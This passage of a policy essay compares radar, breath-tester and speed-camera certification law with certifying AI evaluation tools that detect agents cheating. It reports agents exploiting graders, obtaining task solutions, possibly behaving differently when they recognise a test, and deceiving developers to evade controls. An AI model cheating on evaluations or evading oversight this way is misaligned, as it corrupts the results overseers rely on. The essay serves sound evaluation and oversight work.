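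A laboratory should also test the unit from time to time. In 1982 NHTSA recommended an accuracy test every year. The 2016 guide recommended one at least every 36 months and another after any repair. NHTSA also urged police forces to keep records of every unit's accuracy, maintenance, repairs and calibration, which a court may want to see. These steps were voluntary unless state or local law required them.

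### What officers learn

Officers on the 1982 model course spent 24 hours in the classroom, took a written exam, did at least 16 hours of field practice and then had to demonstrate competence on the road. The current course appears to be shorter. NHTSA's *Speed Measuring Device Operator Training Administrator's Guide* (2018) allows two and a half to three days for radar and lidar together, including breaks. The sessions it lists for radar alone, including the written test, add up to about nine hours. NHTSA recommends a pass mark of 80% and leaves the amount of field practice to the states.

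States adapt this material. The North Carolina Justice Academy's *Supplement for Speed Measuring Instrument Training Courses* (2025) is based on a manual developed with NHTSA and has minor changes for local needs. On a checklist from DPSST, Oregon's police training department, the instructor initials each accuracy check that the trainee performs correctly.

The course treats tracking history as its most essential topic. This is the officer's evidence that a reading belongs to a particular vehicle, and the core module of NHTSA's *Speed-Measuring Device Operator Training* divides it into three parts:

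1. The officer picks out a vehicle and estimates its speed before using the device, while noting its distance and the surroundings.
2. The officer listens to the tone that the unit produces from the Doppler shift. The pitch should suit the speed, and a scratchy tone may mean interference.
3. The officer reads the display, which should be steady and agree with the estimate.

If in any doubt, the officer should not write a ticket. Trainees practise by estimating the speeds of ten vehicles and calculating their average error.

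An officer whose estimates are usually within 5 mph will not notice an error as small as a unit reading 3 mph high, although the tuning fork should reveal it. Estimates do help officers catch large errors and readings from the wrong vehicle. In the shadowing case, an officer driving at 50 mph would have seen a patrol speed of 17 mph on the display and known that something was wrong.

When following traffic, the officer can also test a reading by changing speed slightly. Suppose the patrol car is doing 50 mph and the target 30, but the officer has wrongly set the unit for a faster target. The unit adds the 20 mph difference to 50 and displays 70. If the patrol car speeds up to 52, the difference becomes 22 and the display rises to 74. On the correct setting, the unit would calculate 52 − 22 and still show 30. A reading that changes by 2 mph for every 1 mph change in the patrol car's speed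 means the setting is wrong.

### Why NHTSA removed locks and alarms

NHTSA banned the automatic lock in 1982 and also left out an audio alarm that sounded when a vehicle exceeded a preset speed. The lock occasionally caught a vehicle other than the one the officer was tracking. Officers could be tempted to rely on the alarm instead of building a proper tracking history, and it sometimes interfered with listening to the Doppler tone.

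Both features reversed the order of the tracking history. The officer got a number or a warning first and then looked for a car to match it, and almost any car that seemed fast would appear to match. The 2016 specification still bans both features but allows a manual lock. NHTSA tells officers never to use the automatic features on older units that have them and recommends that a technician disable them.

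Suppose an evaluation tool automatically alerts staff only when a model's cheating rate exceeds 5%. Staff will read the logs behind high rates and remove false alarms, but nobody will read the logs behind low rates, where the tool may have missed cheating. Over many evaluations, the corrected results will be too favourable to the models. It would be better for the tool to withhold every rate until a person has read some of the logs.

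### Routine checks on an evaluation tool

The example tool could have its own version of each radar check.

| Radar check | Counterpart | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal circuit test | The grader judges stored logs with known answers | Faults in the harness |
| Tuning fork | Scripted agents run through the whole tool | Cheating unlike the scripts |
| Tracking history | A person reads some real runs before seeing the verdicts | Rare behaviour |
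| Test every 36 months and after repair | A laboratory repeats its tests on a schedule and after changes | Faults that arise between tests |

Like the internal circuit test, the grader's test on stored logs does not check the part that collects the evidence. Its result would be the same even if the harness had stopped recording half of the agent's commands. Running the scripted agents would expose that fault if the laboratory or user knew what the scripts had done.

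Running the scripts before and after each session would catch lasting faults, such as an update to the grading model halfway through. Catching intermittent faults takes more checks. If a fault affects 5% of runs, running one script at each end of the session would miss it about 90% of the time. Mixing 59 scripted runs in with the real ones would give a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. Scripts are usually cheap to run because they don't need a commercial AI model to act as the agent.

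A laboratory should probably repeat the full tests much more often than every 36 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised a set of 170 tasks less than a year after METR first published results from it. METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, including 40 that got a new definition. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on. Roughly a third of the original tasks were removed or changed in substance.

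The user should also keep a record of each session, including the versions, settings, dates and complete logs. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a full log covers what the agent received, what it did and how the grader judged it. The agent's inputs include the task, the tools and any standing instructions. The record of its actions includes the model's reasoning, its commands and the resulting error messages. The grading record includes the grader's instructions and decision. Without the agent's instructions, a reader often cannot tell whether a shortcut was cheating.

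### Scores that changed when people read the logs

Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test on which an agent that returned nothing had scored 38%. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively badly. Two AI judges then read the logs and the answer key without seeing the official result, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand.

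Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that models solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Some increase in the average success rate was inevitable, because the researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed. The two averages imply a success rate of only about 1.6% on the tasks they removed. The correction therefore depends on whether they were right that those tasks were faulty, but another team had already found many of the same problems.

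The logs also showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy as they were to persuade Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores. This difference would presumably matter to a company choosing a customer-service agent.

Other errors also made models look worse than they were. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, overly strict limits on numerical answers caused a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use in a review of 6,390 logs. Either can make a capable agent appear incapable, which is dangerous if the test measures whether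 an agent can carry out a cyberattack.

Logs can also reveal scores that are too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent supplied with τ-Bench whose built-in examples included real test items. The researchers discovered this only after evaluating the agent, and removed the agent from their analysis. Reading a few logs from a short trial would probably have spared them the full evaluation.

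Logs can be useful long after a test. NIST used an AI tool to search logs from its past evaluations and found agents that had obtained solutions or exploited the grader. People then confirmed each successful case it reported. If NIST had kept only the scores, it would have had to run the agents again, and they might have behaved differently.

### How much a person can read

Many of the British institute's 6,390 logs are dozens of pages long. If each were 30 pages, a person reading at two minutes per page would need 6,390 hours to read them all, or more than three years of full-time work. The longest agent logs run to a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, and a log of that length would take about 50 hours to read.

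A small sample is enough to find common faults. If half of a benchmark's tasks are broken, ten logs from ten randomly chosen tasks will include at least one broken task 99.9% of the time. If 10% are faulty, 50 logs will include a faulty one about 99.5% of the time, though the reader still has to recognise the fault. But a sample can easily miss rare behaviour, and NIST warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating.

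AI tools can read every log and pick out the suspicious ones for people to review. Somebody then has to check the AI reader, and perhaps the checker after that, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the agent's task, and that people can test the reader on logs they have labelled. The money may be better spent on more runs if the test is sound, but more runs on τ-Bench Airline would only have measured performance on the broken tasks more precisely.

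People who check an AI reader have to allow for how they chose their sample. Suppose the example tool flags 20 of 500 runs. A reviewer confirms that all 20 involved cheating, then reads 20 of the other 480 and finds one case the tool missed. In the sample, the tool caught 20 of 21 cheating runs, or 95%. But one missed case in 20 suggests about 24 among the 480, so the tool may have caught only 20 of 44, or 45%. The 45% estimate is very rough because it relies on a single missed case, but the 95% figure would be badly misleading.

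For the example tool, it seems practical to have a person confirm the 20 flagged runs and read 50 others from different tasks. That would take about 12 hours at ten minutes per run, with the harness highlighting every change to a file. The tool's miss rate would still have to come from the laboratory's much larger set of labelled runs.

### Certifying the tool or the operator

The speed-device scheme approved devices and left officers' competence to the states. The same division would be convenient for evaluation tools, because a laboratory can test one tool for everyone but cannot test every user's staff. But the sample list entry treats the person who confirms flagged runs as part of the grader. If a buyer's reviewer accepted every flag without reading the log, the false-alarm rate would return to the automatic grader's, and the listed figure would no longer apply.

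The certificate should cover both the tool and a written procedure for using it, and the reviewer should qualify separately. A practical exam could use 50 labelled logs, with a pass mark of 45. A reviewer who judges 95% of logs correctly would pass about 96% of the time, while one who judges 80% correctly would pass only about 5%. The logs should include cases where the grader was wrong in each direction, since otherwise a reviewer who always agreed with the grader could pass.

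Reviewers would also need supervised practice, much as officers do, and a new examination when agents start cheating in different ways. This would be a burden for a small company that runs two evaluations a year, but it could hire a qualified reviewer for the two days each evaluation requires.

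## What a listing proves in court and before regulators

A court deciding whether to rely on a radar reading may have to answer four questions:

- Is the Doppler effect a sound way to measure speed?
- Does this model of radar use it accurately?
- Was this particular unit working?
- Did the officer use it properly?

NHTSA's list is evidence only about the model. Courts rarely need evidence about the Doppler effect, which nobody disputed in Dade County in 1979. Connecticut courts can take judicial notice of it, accepting it without proof, according to a case note to Connecticut General Statutes § 14-219. A test of one production unit cannot show whether a different unit was working years later, or whether the officer attributed the reading to the right car. Even for the model, the list is only partial evidence, because some listed radars have features that no laboratory tested.

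For a tool that measures cheating, a court would ask whether test tasks are a sound way to measure how often an agent cheats, whether this tool does so accurately, whether the evaluator's copy was working and whether the evaluator followed the procedure. The court would find it much harder to take the method for granted than the Doppler effect, because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

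### How five states treat a reading

State law decides what a radar reading proves, and the states differ a great deal.

| State | Proof about the model | Proof that the unit worked | Proof about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | None for radar | Routine tests, plus an independent test after the arrest | Trained officer, suitable road, verified patrol speed |
| Pennsylvania | Approval by the state | Radar test within the past year | Not within 500 feet after a sign lowering the limit |
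| North Dakota | None | None | None |
| California, if the road's traffic survey is over five years old | NHTSA's standards | Independent calibration within three years | Radar course of at least 24 hours |
| Washington | An expert's certificate or testimony | Officer's testimony and accuracy tests | Proper operation |

Connecticut's section 14-219c, *Use of speed monitoring devices to support a conviction* (2019), grants a "prima facie presumption of accuracy", which stands unless the other side rebuts it, if a competent officer testifies to five conditions. The officer must have had adequate training and experience, the device must have passed its suggested tests, and the road must have offered little chance of distortion. With moving radar, someone must have verified the patrol car's speed. Finally, an expert must have tested the device within a reasonable time after the arrest, by means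 that "do not rely on the internal calibrations" of the device.

That condition excludes a unit that is only consistent with itself, which could still pass the internal circuit test. One court accepted a test done three weeks after the arrest. None of the five conditions concerns the model's design. The statute mentions approval by a state commissioner, but this appears to apply only to devices other than radar, laser and VASCAR (a timing computer). A laser reading that fails one of the conditions loses the presumption but may still be admissible, because an appeal court held that the statute does not set a test for admissibility.

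Pennsylvania comes closest to type approval. Under section 3368 of its Vehicle Code (Counsel Stack), a device must be "of a type approved by the department", and a testing station's certificate is prima facie evidence that the unit was accurate. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2018) noted that the state's courts have long applied this wording literally. The state approves stopwatches individually, by serial number and police department, and publishes no list, according to the Pennsylvania Bulletin. In a contested case, the police must produce both the approval and a certificate of accuracy issued within 60 days of the citation.

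Pennsylvania also gives drivers a margin. Outside school and active work zones, a court cannot convict on a radar reading less than 6 mph over the limit. A reading 2 mph too high, the most NHTSA's tolerance allows, therefore cannot lead to the conviction of a driver who was within the limit. A regulator that used the lower end of the interval around a measured cheating rate would give developers similar protection.

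In North Dakota, radar results "shall be accepted as prima facie evidence" of speed. The state's *Radar evidence in speed violations* does not make this depend on approval, calibration or training. A driver can still challenge the reading, but must find evidence that it was wrong.

California's section 40802, in the version published by FindLaw, cites NHTSA's standards only as a condition for relying on an older engineering survey, not as a general test for admitting radar evidence. The state bars evidence from speed traps, which include radar enforcement on many roads where no engineering survey from the past five years justifies the speed limit. The police can rely on a survey up to seven years old, and sometimes 14, if they meet extra conditions, including that the device "meets or exceeds the minimal operational standards" of NHTSA and that an independent certified facility has calibrated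 it within the previous three years.

Even there, the federal standards may get little attention. The radar entries on the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Traffic Trial Checklist* cover calibration within three years, a check that day and the officer's training, but not NHTSA's standards.

### Washington's attempt to use the list

Washington's legislature considered giving the list force in court. Under the state's rules, the prosecution had to prove that a radar device was designed and constructed to measure speed accurately. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1181* (1998) explains that in *City of Seattle v. Peterson*, a state appeal court refused to take judicial notice that a radar unit was reliable. In *Bellevue v. Lightfoot* (1994), the same court held that prosecutors did not have to prove the technology itself but needed an expert to testify that the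 particular device had passed accuracy tests.

Washington State's HB 1181 would have let courts take judicial notice that a device on NHTSA's list was reliable. Supporters testified that some police staff worked full-time giving unnecessary evidence at hearings. Nobody testified against the bill, and the House passed it 95–0 in 1997 and 93–0 in 1998. A Senate committee then changed it so that the State Patrol, instead of NHTSA, would certify the devices, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report HB 1181* (1998).

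*House Bill 2003* revived the idea in 1999, calling the register a "consumer products list". It again relied on NHTSA's list but left prosecutors to prove calibration and proper operation in each case. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 12 February, and it seems to have gone no further.

Under a Washington court rule, *Speed and Weight Measuring Device*, an expert can submit a signed certificate instead of testifying unless the driver asks, normally at least 30 days before trial, for the expert to appear. If the certificate is inadequate, the court must suppress the reading.

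In *IRLJ 6.6 speed measuring device*, State Patrol engineers Rosario and Hillock (2025) certified the agency's radars, lidars and aircraft equipment under this rule. Their certificate describes radar tests with a signal generator and requires new tests of each device at least every two years. It relies on the State Patrol's own tests and the engineers' opinion, and its description of the programme does not mention NHTSA's list. The engineers supervise the maintenance of the equipment they certify, so they are hardly independent, but the driver can summon them and ask how they reached their opinion, which is not possible with an entry on a list.

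### When a law cites a list that has ended

If the Washington bill had passed, no new radar could have qualified once NHTSA's list was retired, and courts would have had to decide whether a device on the last edition still qualified.

California's law is less exposed because it cites NHTSA's standards. The 2016 specification still exists, and a prosecutor could use an old edition of the list to show that a model once met that specification. A radar verified only against IEEE 2450 is a harder case. IEEE 2450 was developed from NHTSA's specification, so the radar probably meets most or all of NHTSA's requirements, but a court might want someone to compare the two documents. NHTSA did not address state laws in its notice.

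Georgia's Department of Public Safety has posted the November 2022 edition of NHTSA's list on its website. A state that relies on such a copy can go years without noticing that the original has changed or been discontinued. A law that gives weight to a list of AI evaluation tools should therefore name the body that keeps it and specify which edition applies to a given result and what happens if the body closes.

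### The code inside an approved breath tester

Breath testers resemble AI evaluation tools more closely than radar does, because their software combines several measurements into the result. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110, which New Jersey police were using to replace an older instrument. Its maker, Draeger, at first refused to show the defendants the device's source code. A retired judge heard four months of testimony without the code and found the device reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent it back so two software companies, one chosen by each side, could examine the code.

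They found an error in how the program stored breath readings. When a driver's first two samples disagreed too much, the officer took a third, for a total of six readings. The program had set aside memory for only four, and it overwrote one reading. If that reading was the lowest, the device could report a higher alcohol level than it should have. Tests with two samples would never have triggered the fault.

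The printed report still showed all six individual readings correctly, so the court did not throw out the affected tests. It ordered the State to recalculate each test's result with a corrected formula.

Both independent experts also missed a feature in the code. As the device's fuel cell aged, the program could raise that cell's reading by up to a quarter of its difference from a separate infrared reading. The court learned of this only when Draeger's programmer described it on the witness stand. It found the adjustment scientifically sound, partly because the device had correctly measured solutions of known strength, but conceded that the adjustment undercut Draeger's marketing, which had presented the two readings as independent. Source-code review and tests on known references each caught things the other could miss.

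The court held that the Alcotest was generally reliable and its results admissible, subject to conditions. It rejected the software's doubled tolerance between readings and required calibration every six months instead of every year. Only the manufacturer could change the software, and each report had to show the version number. The State had to give notice of future revisions in enough detail to identify what had changed.

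Although the court had found the device generally reliable, the State still had to prove in each case that the device was in working order, that the operator was certified and that the operator had followed the official procedure. The court's conditions were also hard to enforce. Five years later, lawyers for twenty defendants argued that the State had never revised the software as the court required. The court rejected their challenge and again found the test reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

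### A missing thermometer reading

The challenge to Alcotest breath tests in *New Jersey v. Cassidy* (2018) concerned calibration and did not require proof that the device was badly designed. To calibrate a device, a police coordinator was supposed to heat alcohol solutions to about 34°C, the temperature of human breath, and confirm this with a thermometer traceable to NIST. Prosecutors charged one coordinator with skipping the thermometer check and falsely certifying the work. Police had taken breath samples from 20,667 people on devices he had calibrated.

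The State argued that the thermometer was an extra precaution, because two other probes also measured the temperature, no other state using the Alcotest required the thermometer, and ten things would have to go wrong at once before a result became doubtful. The judge who heard the evidence found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger made and calibrated both probes, and neither was traceable, so nobody knew how uncertain their readings were. The state bar association argued that skipping the thermometer step added uncertainty that nobody could calculate.

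The New Jersey Supreme Court held that 20,667 results from machines calibrated without a traceable thermometer were inadmissible because the State could not meet its burden of showing that they were reliable. The court did not find that the results were wrong, and most of them may well have been right.

Years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court (2024) was still deciding how prosecutors should identify earlier convictions affected by the missing step, and it ordered the public release of a redacted database. If dozens of evaluators relied on one company to check a shared AI grader and the company skipped the check, every result since the last good check would likewise be in doubt.

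New Jersey never got a comparable ruling on the replacement model, the Alcotest 9510. In May 2023 the court took up one driver's challenge and paused many other cases. A dispute over who should pay the defence's experts took up much of the next two and a half years. The court twice declined to make the State pay, and the driver eventually withdrew. On 19 December 2025 the court dismissed the matter without deciding whether the device was reliable, as its *Notice and Order* (2025) explains. Drivers can still challenge the device's reliability in individual cases.

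The State was right that defendants normally pay for their own experts. But this driver's case represented thousands of others. Few people would spend that much to contest one charge, so a right to challenge an approved instrument is of limited use without a way to fund the challenge.

### German drivers and the missing data

German courts treat readings from approved speed cameras as the product of a "standardised measurement procedure". The Oberlandesgericht Bremen, an appeal court, defines this as a technical procedure with fixed conditions and steps, so that the same circumstances should give the same result. A driver normally has to identify a specific sign of error before a court will examine the reading. Fromm, a German traffic lawyer, describes defence lawyers' objection that drivers could not find specific errors without the data.

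The dispute reached Saarland's constitutional court (Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes). A Traffistar S 350 laser device had recorded a driver at 27 km/h over the limit after the deduction for tolerance, and the authorities fined the driver €100. The driver's lawyer asked for the raw measurements, but the device did not store them. On 5 July 2019 the court held that convicting the driver on a reading the defence could not check violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective defence. It set the convictions aside without finding that the device was inaccurate.

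Other courts disagreed. According to the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW, the appeal court in Cologne considered these demands excessive and noted that the ruling applied only in Saarland. The appeal court in Düsseldorf did not require storage either, according to a statement from Stadt Oberhausen, a city in its district. In a case that the Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg describes, a court-appointed expert called a reading of 157 km/h plausible but could not check whether it was correct, because the manufacturer had not released the raw data.

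The Federal Constitutional Court took a narrower approach on 12 November 2020, holding that drivers are in principle entitled to information that the authorities hold outside the case file. Fromm (2021), in *Scope of the right of access to the files of the person*, considers the decision extremely significant for drivers. However, a driver must ask in time for specific information that relates to the alleged offence and is recognisably relevant to the defence. The ruling gives access to existing data but does not require a device to create them.

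Germany's national metrology institute, the PTB, has used the relevance condition to argue against wider disclosure. In *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung*, it says that the other readings from a session, and the number of readings the device rejected, cannot help anyone check one particular reading. This may be right for a fault that affects a single car, but it is less convincing for a badly aligned camera, which might misread many cars in a similar way.

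In a later complaint, reproduced by Omnilex (2023), a driver challenged authorities' use of a device that does not store its measurement data. The driver had been fined €70 after a reading from a Leivtec XV3. In June 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint because the driver had not adequately explained why the constitution would require the data to be stored.

By then the Leivtec XV3, an approved model, was known to misread speeds under certain conditions. Independent experts found the fault in 2021, followed by the PTB, and the manufacturer asked the police to stop using the device. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders test approved instruments, because people with a reason to look for the fault found it after the approving body had missed it.

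AI evaluations should meet the Saarland standard more easily, since a harness can save everything the agent did. Secrecy about the tasks or the model is a more likely obstacle.

### Daubert and machine-generated evidence

American federal courts screen technical evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. A judge considers whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether the field generally accepts it. The judge weighs these factors, so a method can fail one and still be admissible. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires the expert to have enough data and to have applied the method reliably to the case.

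Many states use a Daubert-type test, while others rely mainly on general acceptance. New Jersey still used general acceptance in criminal cases when it decided *Cassidy*, but switched to a Daubert-type test in 2023.

A listing for the example tool would help with several Daubert factors. The laboratory's reference cases show that the tool is testable, the specification supplies standards, and the invented list entry gives error rates. General acceptance would be harder to show, because researchers still disagree about what counts as cheating. The listing also could not show that the evaluator had used the tool properly on the model in dispute.

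Error rates from a listing need care when the dispute is about a single run. The entry reports that the grader and reviewer together catch 95% of cheating and flag at most 0.2% of honest runs. If an agent cheats in 4% of runs, then up to about one flagged run in 21 is honest:

share of flagged runs that are honest = (0.96 × 0.002) ÷ (0.96 × 0.002 + 0.04 × 0.95) ≈ 4.8%

If the agent cheats in only 0.8% of runs, the figure rises to about one in five. A customer who sued over one alleged act of cheating would therefore need the log of that run, not just the tool's good record.

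Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to prevent this by requiring machine output to satisfy Rule 702 whenever a witness giving the same information would have to. The proposal exempts the "output of simple scientific instruments".

The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. As of December 2026, it is not law, and under the usual timetable for federal rules it could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

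Rule 707 would probably apply to a cheating rate that a party offered as a printout without an expert witness, because the figure depends on an AI grader's judgement and a statistical method, and the tool is plainly not a simple instrument. If an expert presented the same figure, Rule 702 would already apply. Rule 707 would probably not cover the raw log of an agent's commands, which involves no inference and which a party would mainly have to show is authentic. The rule also would not bind state courts or govern what a developer reports to a regulator.

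One objection is that a listing might encourage parties to do without experts. A judge cannot question a printout about why the grader treated a shortcut as cheating. In *Chun*, the New Jersey court held that the Alcotest's report did not give a defendant the right to cross-examine its source, but it still required the operator to be available to testify. For an AI evaluation, the useful witness would be someone who had run the tool and read the logs.

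### Where evaluation results already matter

Regulators can use evaluation results without following the rules that govern a trial. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Capability benchmarks are among the criteria for identifying these models. Developers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document adversarial testing.

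The Act gives official European standards a legal effect similar to that of a list of approved tools, though it creates no such list. A developer that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until a standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation, appoint independent experts and request access to the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

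California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for some statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Relying on a listed tool would strengthen a developer's claim to that exception, unless the developer knew that the tool was unsuitable.

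Under the Californian law, if a model deceives its developer to evade controls, the deception can count as a safety incident that the developer must report, unless it happens within an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. A cheating rate would matter under this law mainly if the developer used it to assess catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. Its start date is 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. A duty like that would help an outside expert more than a published summary would.

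States have also used ordinary consumer law against developers. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed either to explain what such figures meant and how it had calculated them, or to have an independent auditor substantiate its claims.

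To support that claim at 95% confidence, someone would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, this would have taken 10,000 hours. If a certification body had published the lowest severe-error rate the tool could support, the problem would have been obvious before the advertisement appeared.

Several states have sued AI developers over alleged harm to users, often children. In such a case, a state might use an evaluation to prove that a chatbot gave harmful answers at a certain rate, and the tool's accuracy would then be central. It might also use an internal result to show that the developer had been warned and did nothing. A rough result could be enough for that, since even an inaccurate warning may oblige a careful company to investigate.

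Trials differ from much of regulation in the same way. A court usually has to decide on the evidence before it, under a fixed standard of proof. A regulator that receives a reported cheating rate of 4% can ask for the logs, order another test or wait for the next version. It can reasonably act on weaker evidence when it is only deciding what to investigate, but it should be as strict as a court before it fines anyone. A regulator could use a listing to decide which results to accept without further questions, but should not use it to decide whether a developer broke the law.

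### Whether a listed tool deserves deference

The best argument for a list came from police in Washington. Without a list, each case may need an expert to explain the same tool, and the outcome may depend on which side can afford a better expert. The Alcotest 9510 dispute took two and a half years and settled nothing about the device. A list would also set a minimum standard, so that a judge with no training in statistics could at least reject a tool whose maker had never measured its false alarms.

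Judges may treat this minimum assurance as proof that a result is right. Approval did not prevent a programming error in the Alcotest or measurement errors in the Leivtec XV3. A listing also doesn't show whether a calibration was missed, and New Jersey's 20,667 doubtful samples came from machines whose general reliability the state's highest court had already accepted. Deferring to a listing would be even riskier for AI tools, because an agent that cheats in a new way could suddenly make a listed grader inaccurate.

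A sensible compromise would let a listing create a rebuttable presumption only about the tool's design and tested error rates. The party using the result would still have to prove which version was used, that the tool was checked before and after the session, and how the evaluation was conducted. Connecticut treats radar in roughly this way, but its presumption covers the reading itself and depends on proof about the unit and its use.

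The presumption would be unfair if the other side could not look for errors. Publishing the test tasks would spoil them, so a court can instead give the opposing expert the tasks, the complete logs, the grader's instructions and a working copy of the tool under a confidentiality order, much as a court gave software companies access to Draeger's code. The expert should be able to rerun the grader on the disputed logs and try it on new cases. If the toolmaker refused, the court could withdraw the presumption or exclude the result.

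The cheating rule, error rates, known faults, past versions and failed test results should be public from the start, because people need them before they know whether they have a dispute. Publishing a miss rate for each broad type of cheating would do little to help developers exploit the grader's weaknesses, though a toolmaker may object to it on those grounds. A detailed account of how to fool the grader could be restricted to the laboratory and the opposing expert.

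A list could also keep newer tools out of court. Suppose a listed grader catches 80% of a new kind of cheating and an unlisted one catches 95%. If courts admitted only listed tools, they would have to rely on the worse grader until the laboratory had tested the better one. Courts should let a party offer the unlisted tool and prove its accuracy in the ordinary way, preferably by running it on the certification body's sealed set of labelled runs. The body would have to offer that test to anyone at a reasonable price, including a defendant who wanted to challenge a listed tool with a better one.
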